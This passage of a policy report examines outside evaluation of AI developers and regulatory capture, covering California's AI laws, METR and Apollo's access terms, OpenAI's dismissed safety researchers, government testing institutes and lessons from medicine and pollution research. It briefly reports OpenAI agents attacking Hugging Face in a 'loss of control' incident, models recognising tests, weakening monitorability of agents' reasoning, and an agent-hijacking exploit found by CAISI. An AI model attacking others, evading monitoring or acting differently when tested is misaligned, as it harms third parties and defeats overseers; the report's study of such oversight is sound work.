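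California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new advanced model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but SB 53 doesn't require them to hire any. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But to prove that a statement was false, the state would often need records that only the company holds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much like SB 53 but requires faster reporting of incidents and creates a new office to oversee developers.

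These laws attach legal consequences to a document that was voluntary, which makes an outright lie riskier but does less to prevent a badly chosen test. Boeing, for example, could have reported every result honestly and still assumed that pilots react in four seconds.

Lawsuits can uncover more, as the tobacco litigation showed. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal records that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish. But it would obtain them after the harm, whereas the FDA reads a company's data before a drug goes on sale.

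California is also preparing for outside checks. In September, Governor Newsom signed two bills on "independent verification organisations". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes these as groups that a government would license to test whether companies meet safety criteria. One bill creates a framework for them, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. The only federal measure is the non-binding White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

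### Evaluators' money and access

Until governments do more of this work, much of it falls to a few small organisations, which disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. The UK's AI Security Institute has also supported it, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice. In August, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. David Sacks still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic.

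Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for the market rate, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under review. Refusing outcome-based fees removes the most obvious incentive to report favourably, but an evaluator that needs the next contract may still hesitate to publish a harsh report. METR has less to lose financially, though it would struggle to do its work if developers stopped giving it access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question was whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

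Access and publication terms vary from one project to the next.

| Project in 2026 | What the evaluators could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models and some non-public information | The companies approved each piece of non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
| METR's review of OpenAI's July incident | Records of the agents' behaviour, over six days on site | A public report in which METR described important redactions |
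| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff, over three weeks | A broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Training data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews, over 11 weeks | A public report without most of the evidence METR found most useful |

The terms for the risk report, set out in METR (2026), separate the power to withhold evidence from the power to change METR's conclusion. A developer with only the first power can still leave readers unable to judge whether the conclusion is right, so it matters whether METR can tell them that something is missing. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR couldn't do this in the test of OpenAI's monitoring, although METR and Redwood expected more openness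 in future. OpenAI received a 61-page version and told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The review of the July incident was probably the best-known outside investigation of an AI company that year. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work, and METR took no payment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed no information that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But the review concentrated on one week in July and did not cover three things a regulator would probably want to know about: earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem.

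The three people also couldn't read all the material in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR has since asked for much broader access in such cases, so that outside investigators can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

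### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. This would address a weakness of short visits, because outsiders can ask for specific files only if they know the files exist.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. One condition was that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with AI developers. Accenture appears to fail that condition,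 because it helps companies and governments adopt AI and in December 2025 had announced a plan to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Anthropic expects to use several evaluators and thinks pooled or government funds should eventually pay for them.

OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that a model could secretly work against its developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens its report.

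Apollo faces tighter limits on what it learns in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo could check the records it has for the test, or ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but not what the engineer had said. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and requests for confirmation also alert the company to what the evaluators have heard.

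The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within it, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, one of the purposes Anthropic gave for embedding evaluators.

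Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Such conversations "help you find your blind spots," she said. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on its approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not decide so much of what a truly independent investigation covers. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it objects to come largely from the announcements themselves.

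The agreements therefore give outsiders more than they had before, and clearly less than an employee has.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the only people who know which records an evaluator should request. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the July incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

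The three researchers believe OpenAI fired them on a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He objected that "talking to METR was my job", and suspects the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Their posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a joint letter, the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

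OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the decision to fire them. It also agreed with the researchers that outside assessors were important, and five weeks later it signed the agreements with the four organisations. OpenAI has not published its evidence for the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

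AI companies worry that evaluators could pass their secrets to rivals. METR already limits information about unreleased models to the staff directly involved, who use codenames for them, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may find it safer to say nothing to the next evaluator. Publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that problem without revealing secrets.

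### Government testing institutes

A government body could avoid relying on either fees or donors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about a seventh of what METR recently raised. AISI can therefore test many more models than CAISI, and it has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often at lower pay.

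Neither institute has powers like the FDA's. Developers give them access under voluntary agreements, and AISI can't stop a release. Its staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality may encourage companies to share more, and ministers can still learn what the institute finds, but the public has to trust that someone acts on the findings. The column argues that the British government should give AISI real authority, because there is little point in monitoring a dangerous technology without the power to stop it.

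Even voluntary testing can find flaws that a developer has missed. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product, its own experts, and the freedom to keep trying after the first attempt failed.

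The American institute has also relied on industry for staff. In February 2025, under its earlier name, it chose Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's main business was selling training data to AI developers, so it would be testing the products of potential customers. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. A developer could therefore have kept a bad result from the regulator as well as the public, whereas drug regulators did see the failed antidepressant trials that manufacturers kept out of the journals.

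More money and authority would not solve every problem, because the tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the test settings. A model that behaves well in a simulated office may behave differently in a real one, especially if it can recognise a test, as Astra sometimes did. An inspector with full access could confirm that a developer had run its evaluation honestly and still not know how the model would behave after release.

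## Does company evidence change the rules that governments adopt?

A developer's unchecked evidence can weaken a rule only if officials act on it. Some studies of American rulemaking suggest that business submissions change rules, although the findings conflict. AI researchers have measured what companies send to federal agencies and what experts and journalists think happens next, but they haven't measured the effect on rules. Two episodes in California come closer to a test, because the public record shows some of what companies asked for and what the state then did.

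### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that scholars accept weak evidence of capture. A typical study shows that an agency's decisions match what an industry wanted, and stops there. Carpenter's standard asks for more. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that other people can contest;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted;
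3. show that the industry acted with the intention of moving policy, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Suppose the heater company wants a carbon monoxide limit of 30 parts per million and the agency adopts it. The agency may have taken the number from a hospital study before the company contacted anyone. A critic would have a much better case if an earlier draft had set the limit at 10, there was evidence that 10 was better for the public, the company had objected, and a memo showed that staff relied on that objection when they raised the limit.

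Even a vivid document may not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only what one interested observer expected. They also criticize an inference by the economist Kip Viscusi about a workplace limit on cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied with the limit, and Viscusi concluded that they now liked it because it kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that the rule may have survived through inertia or public support.

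West Virginia's 2002 drinking-water limit is a stronger case than either of these, because DuPont could hardly dispute its own internal figure as a measure of safety. But there is no evidence of what limit the state would have chosen without advice from DuPont's consulting firm.

The public interest is usually much harder to pin down. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case meets their definition without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest, but they consider even its evidence of capture weaker than people generally assume.

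In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one way round the difficulty: define the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency that favours an industry over the purpose of its statute would then count as acting against the public interest. This approach is less useful for AI, where much of the dispute is over whether to pass a statute, and companies lobby legislators as well as agencies.

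*Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) reserves the word "capture" for outsiders' control over an agency's decisions and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for capture. Some influence may even benefit the public. In the formal model of *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry can pull an official towards its own preferences by producing information that also makes the rule better. The industry would have less reason to produce this information if it could not sway the official, so an official who is immune to influence is not always best for the public.

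### What companies cite when they comment on AI policy

Public comments are the easiest part of this process to study because agencies generally have to publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related dockets (an agency's files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates from mass campaigns, reports that commenters had attached, and 10,452 comments of less than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments.

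Tran and colleagues then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each citation and the sentence it supported, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. On hand-annotated comments, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the citation type, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. Finally, they sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

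| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not statistically different from business.

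A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with an estimated ten for a university comment of the same length. Businesses cited websites far more than anything else. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations.

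Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture. This is a fair reading of the citation counts, but their method leaves out much of what Wagner meant by the term. Wagner was worried about sheer volume, and they adjusted for length. In their model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would have about as many. They also left out attached reports, where a company might put its own data. Counting citations also misses unpublished tests that a company describes in the body of a comment without citing anything, which may be the evidence an official most needs from it.

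Tran and colleagues found that AI businesses did not cite their own work noticeably more than other commenters did. They had expected businesses to do so because Lauber and colleagues had found this pattern in the food industry's submissions on public health. Slightly more than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, and just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society organisations and nine were universities.

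Businesses did cite preprints more often than other groups when citing their own research. Preprints made up 75 of their 117 self-citations (64.1%), compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. An official who used one of these business preprints would often be relying on company research that no journal or conference had reviewed. However, preprints are normal in AI, and 43.5% of the distinct preprints that commenters cited later passed peer review. The 117 citations may also come from a few companies. The confidence interval for the 64.1% figure (55% to 72%) appears to treat each citation as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

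Tran and colleagues also write that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but their figures contradict this. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research that universities cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses.

The "honest brokers" of the title are commenters who widen an official's choices, while "issue advocates" argue for one of them. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. But the data do not record which policies a comment favoured, and a campaign group could cite 20 sources that all support the same ban.

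The data also do not show whether any official read the citations or acted on them. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. The study does not cover meetings or lobbying. Wei and colleagues report that industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In Europe, industry took part in 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. A company that makes its main argument in those meetings has less need to put evidence in a public comment.

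### Whether comments change final rules

Research on other subjects has tracked whether comments influenced the final rule. Studies from around 2000 found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Yackee and Yackee reported in 2006 that business commenters, but not others, influenced the content of final rules. That finding supports the suspicion that companies get the rules they want, but it does not show that this harmed the public.

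In Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies that cited a public comment left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A company whose name appears throughout an agency's explanation of a rule may therefore have had no effect on the rule.

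Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split 36 sets of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The comments may not explain this difference, because controversial rules attract more comments and may also need more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be zero.

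Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. The agency must have had other reasons for these, which could include its own reconsideration, orders from the White House, or conversations not recorded in the docket. Organisations did not seem to win the more important changes either. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations were the majority of commenters on 87% of those the agency only reworded and 57% of those it changed in substance. But Fan and Yao had to guess which commenters were organisations from the titles of the comments, and the category includes charities and local governments as well as companies.

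Two smaller findings suggest how company evidence might still matter. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which companies are often best placed to supply. Hemmerich and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that in comments on the US Food and Drug Administration's tobacco rules, opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had not passed peer review or whose authors had conflicts of interest. Officials who want data may therefore get much of it from the side with weaker sources, though they may also notice that the sources are weaker.

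All of these studies start from a draft the agency has already published. One European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the period before a draft exists may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like. If a company persuaded the EPA to leave an obligation out of the first draft, Fan and Yao's data would not show it.

### What experts and journalists report

People who work on AI policy report some industry influence at this earlier stage. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, none of whom they knew to be working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, interviewees identified agenda-setting as an important way in which industry influences AI policy. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10, and the selective release or withholding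 of information in nine. Information overload, the problem that worried Wagner, came up in only one.

The interviewees' examples are more informative than the counts. One described how companies prefer to argue about engineering details, where they have more data than anyone else, so that a political question turns into a technical one. Another pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. An interviewee discussing academic capture described companies supporting people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". This is industrial selection, and the researchers could be entirely sincere when they later advise a legislator.

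Most of the interviewees did not think that capture had already happened in American AI policy, so the figure of ten out of 17 is the number of interviews that treated academic capture as an important channel, not an estimate of how often research has changed a rule. The method may have raised the counts, because the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered. A staff member can truthfully report that a company made an argument and that a senator later repeated it, but the senator may have believed it already.

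Birhane and colleagues instead studied 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people independently coded each article for 27 mechanisms of capture and, after discussing their disagreements, found 249 instances. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35.

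The results also depended on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The average Reuters article had about two mechanisms in the earlier periods and about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more active by then, or Reuters may have reported more of what they did.

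A company can use some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining of unfair treatment, without changing anyone's mind. Others, such as disregarding an existing law, may harm the public without changing the law. Reporters can establish that a company lobbied a minister much more easily than they can establish why the minister made a decision, and influence that succeeds quietly may never be reported. The 249 instances are therefore useful as a list of places to look for capture. The next step would be to trace one of them to a particular clause in a law.

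### The veto of California's SB 1047

SB 1047 has the fullest public record of any American AI bill that companies fought. The California legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

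The clearest evidence of company influence predates the veto. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature asking for specific changes to the bill. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. He said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

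This case is rare because the company's action, its intention and a change in the text are all on record. The public-interest part of Carpenter's test remains unproved. Anthropic considered the science too young for detailed rules and argued that the threat of liability would make developers careful. A critic could answer that punishing developers after a catastrophe is too late. The amendments show that Anthropic had influence, but they do not establish capture, because each side had a reasonable argument.

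The veto is harder to trace to company influence. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill and clearly meant to stop it. Newsom's call for empirical evidence in his veto message echoed many of the bill's opponents. But he also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible would not welcome a wider law. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

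Research may have influenced Newsom's decision through the academics he chose as advisers. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes would help the state develop guardrails for AI. Li, a co-founder of World Labs, had publicly opposed the bill and helped write the September 2024 call for a high standard of evidence. Cuéllar and Chayes joined the revised version in 2025. Academic capture would require that a company influenced these researchers and that they then influenced Newsom. Li's business interest is a reason to ask about the first step, but nobody has shown that it changed her view of the bill. The second step is also uncertain, because Newsom may have made up his mind first and then chosen researchers who agreed with him, as companies do.

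Newsom also had reasons that did not depend on research. Many leading AI companies are based in California, and prominent members of his party, including Nancy Pelosi, had spoken out against the bill.

It is easier to show that policy moved in the companies' direction. Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require an outside audit and therefore demands less of developers than the California bill he had vetoed a year earlier. Whether it is also worse for the public is still in dispute. Carpenter's idea of reading the public interest from statutes doesn't help settle this, because the vetoed bill never became a statute.

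The largest gap in the evidence is whether the companies caused Newsom's veto. His staff's memos, early drafts of the veto message and notes of his meetings with companies might fill it. The case for influence would be strong if he had planned to sign the bill and changed his mind after a company gave him a study, but weak if his staff had recommended a veto before the companies' campaign began.

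### The verification laws of 2026

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on independent verification organisations and AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the legislation. A critic looking only for agreement between companies and the law would find it more easily here than in the veto, where the companies disagreed with one another.

But it is not clear that these laws moved policy towards the companies. They appear to add oversight compared with SB 53, but a system of private verifiers looks easier on developers than the compulsory yearly audits in SB 1047 or a state agency that runs its own tests. David Sacks might instead compare the laws with a market that has no verifiers. His concern would become real if customers or courts came to expect a certificate that small developers could not afford. Anyone who claims that the laws shifted policy has to choose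 one of these starting points and defend it.

The companies' intentions are also unclear, because endorsing a finished bill is consistent with several motives. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said an AI company might support regulation because it sincerely wants to protect public safety, because it sees a political advantage when a competitor is behaving in an unpopular way, or because it wants the law to require what it already does. Yew and Judge would add that a company may accept a mild law to avoid a strict one.

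A company's requests during drafting would be better evidence. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm, which could have been worth a great deal to a company facing a large claim for damages. If a developer had asked for the clause in writing, the request would be close to proof of what the developer wanted, but not proof that the legislature acted because of it.

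Legislators also had other reasons to pass the laws. The July attack on Hugging Face gave them a strong reason to want outside checks, whatever the companies said. The attack cannot explain why SB 813 was proposed, since the bill was already more than a year old, but it may help explain why the bill passed.

No published study has traced any part of either law to company research. A researcher could try to do so by adapting Fan and Yao's method. She would split each version of the bills into separate obligations, mark what changed between versions, and match each change to the letters requesting it and to any studies cited in the legislature's committee analyses. If companies had requested most of the changes that weakened obligations, and the analyses relied on the companies' own evaluations to justify those changes, the second and third parts of Carpenter's test would be much closer to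 proven. This method would still miss requests that companies made only in private meetings.

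## Which safeguards keep research independent, and how well do they work?

Companies can bias the evidence at any of the five steps between a research question and a regulation, and most safeguards protect only one or two of those steps.

| Link | What a heater company might do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Pay for studies of ventilation and none of its heaters | Pooled funding, public computing power |
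| Designing the study | Test heaters only in warm rooms | Independent auditors, outsiders' right to run their own tests |
| Publishing the result | Withhold three bad tests out of ten | Registration, duties to report |
| Informing the regulator | Send in a study without saying who paid for it | Disclosure, access to full records |
| Deciding whether to act | Ask for a larger study | Rules that produce evidence before anyone has proved harm |

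Medicine and pollution control have used several of these safeguards for decades, so there is some evidence on how well they work. In AI, most are new, voluntary or missing.

### Telling readers who paid

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Researchers name their funder, and readers decide how far to trust the result. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. But the doctors discounted rigorous company trials as much as weak ones, so disclosure made them more cautious without helping them tell good research from bad.

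Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make the person who discloses it give more biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Scientists have reputations to protect and may behave better than the advisers in this experiment, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a declared conflict is harmless.

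Papers often don't disclose industry funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its funding or fellowships, while a large publication database listed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The two numbers count different things, and some recipients may have published nothing, but the gap suggests underreporting because active researchers usually write several papers each. Some authors named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of them consider the money irrelevant. They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts of interest more than once, share a database of those conflicts, and treat a failure to disclose as an ethical breach that can lead to retraction.

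The main AI conferences have different rules on disclosing funding and conflicts of interest. The NeurIPS instructions for 2025 required authors to declare their funding and any related financial interests, but only in the final version of an accepted paper, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote it. ICML, another leading conference, suggested that authors thank their funders but did not require it. The main conferences on language technology have not required authors to declare conflicts of interest. Disclosure at these conferences therefore does little to help reviewers decide what to accept, though it can help an official who reads the paper later.

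### Registering studies in advance

A register makes it harder to hide unwelcome results, because outsiders can see which studies a sponsor started. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration, which suggests that registration helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found a larger change in big, publicly funded American heart-disease trials. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, because it leaves a new treatment less to improve. If registration explains much of the rest, it restrains publicly funded researchers as well as companies.

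American law gives the sponsors of many clinical trials a year to post their results on a public register, but many miss the deadline. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, and found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of them and met the deadline for 41%. Companies complied more often than universities, and the government had not fined anyone. Someone also has to check published trials against their registered plans. Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough for a letter to the journal. The journals published 23 of the letters.

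Technology research has the same problem with fewer rules. Journals don't usually require companies to register experiments on their users, even when the experiments measure health or well-being. One study from Meta's 2020 election project disclosed about three dozen departures from its registered plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that a company can look at the data first and then decide whether to register a study with academics. They propose that journals require registration and approval from an independent ethics board for all research on people, including experiments that companies run as part of ordinary business. They suggest that governments could also require companies to list their internal experiments, even if the results stay private.

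AI evaluations would be even easier to hide than drug trials, which involve hospitals and hundreds of patients who know the trial took place. A developer can run an evaluation overnight, dislike the score, change the instructions and register the second attempt as the first. A register of AI evaluations would therefore need an inspector who could check it against the developer's computing logs.

### Pooled funding and the Health Effects Institute

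Registration doesn't affect which questions a company pays for. One remedy is to pool the money and let someone else choose the studies. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. Greenbaum (2022), in *The Experience of the Health Effects Institute*, traces it to a 1977 law that required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and each produced what he calls "dueling, defensive science". The head of the agency and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up a body that both sides could trust.

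The EPA and the vehicle industry have typically each paid about half of the Health Effects Institute's costs, and an independent board governs the institute. *About HEI* describes two expert committees, one for research and one for review, which are independent of the sponsors and of each other. Separating the committees matters because people who chose and oversaw a study may be reluctant to find fault with it.

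The institute faced its best-known test after the EPA set new limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency relied partly on the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. It also used an American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults, in which the difference was 17%. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the society asked the institute to arrange an independent check, which it did in stages:

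1. An expert panel held a competition for the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
2. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested which questions to examine.
3. Krewski's team compared a sample of the data with the original records and repeated the original calculations.
4. The team tried other statistical methods and added factors that the first analyses had left out, such as physical activity.
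5. A separate panel reviewed the results.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports increases in mortality risk associated with particle pollution of 28% for the Harvard data and 18% for the society's, close to the original estimates of 26% and 17%. Most of the alternative methods the reanalysis team tried barely changed the findings. However, the link between particles and deaths weakened in the society's data when the team included sulphur dioxide or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Harvard data, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the decline in pollution over time, but it remained statistically significant.

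Vehicle makers were paying about half of the institute's usual budget, yet the reanalysis upheld evidence for a rule that industry critics had attacked. This is good evidence that the money didn't control the conclusion, but it is a single case, and nobody appears to have systematically compared the institute's studies with similar ones that companies funded directly. Sponsors may still have some influence on what the institute studies, because it invites government, industry and others to help guide its priorities.

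The balance between sponsors also depends on politics. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for its main air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry gave about $5.3 million in both years. The EPA paid another $5.1 million under separate contracts for energy research, so it still contributed more than industry in total. But a government that wanted less research on car exhaust could cut the main grant again and leave the institute more dependent on carmakers.

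AI developers could pay into a similar pool, with a government matching their contributions. Pooled money would not be enough to keep research independent where a company also controls the data. Eight charitable foundations paid for the research in Social Science One, but Facebook's data still arrived late and incomplete.

### Paying auditors in Gujarat

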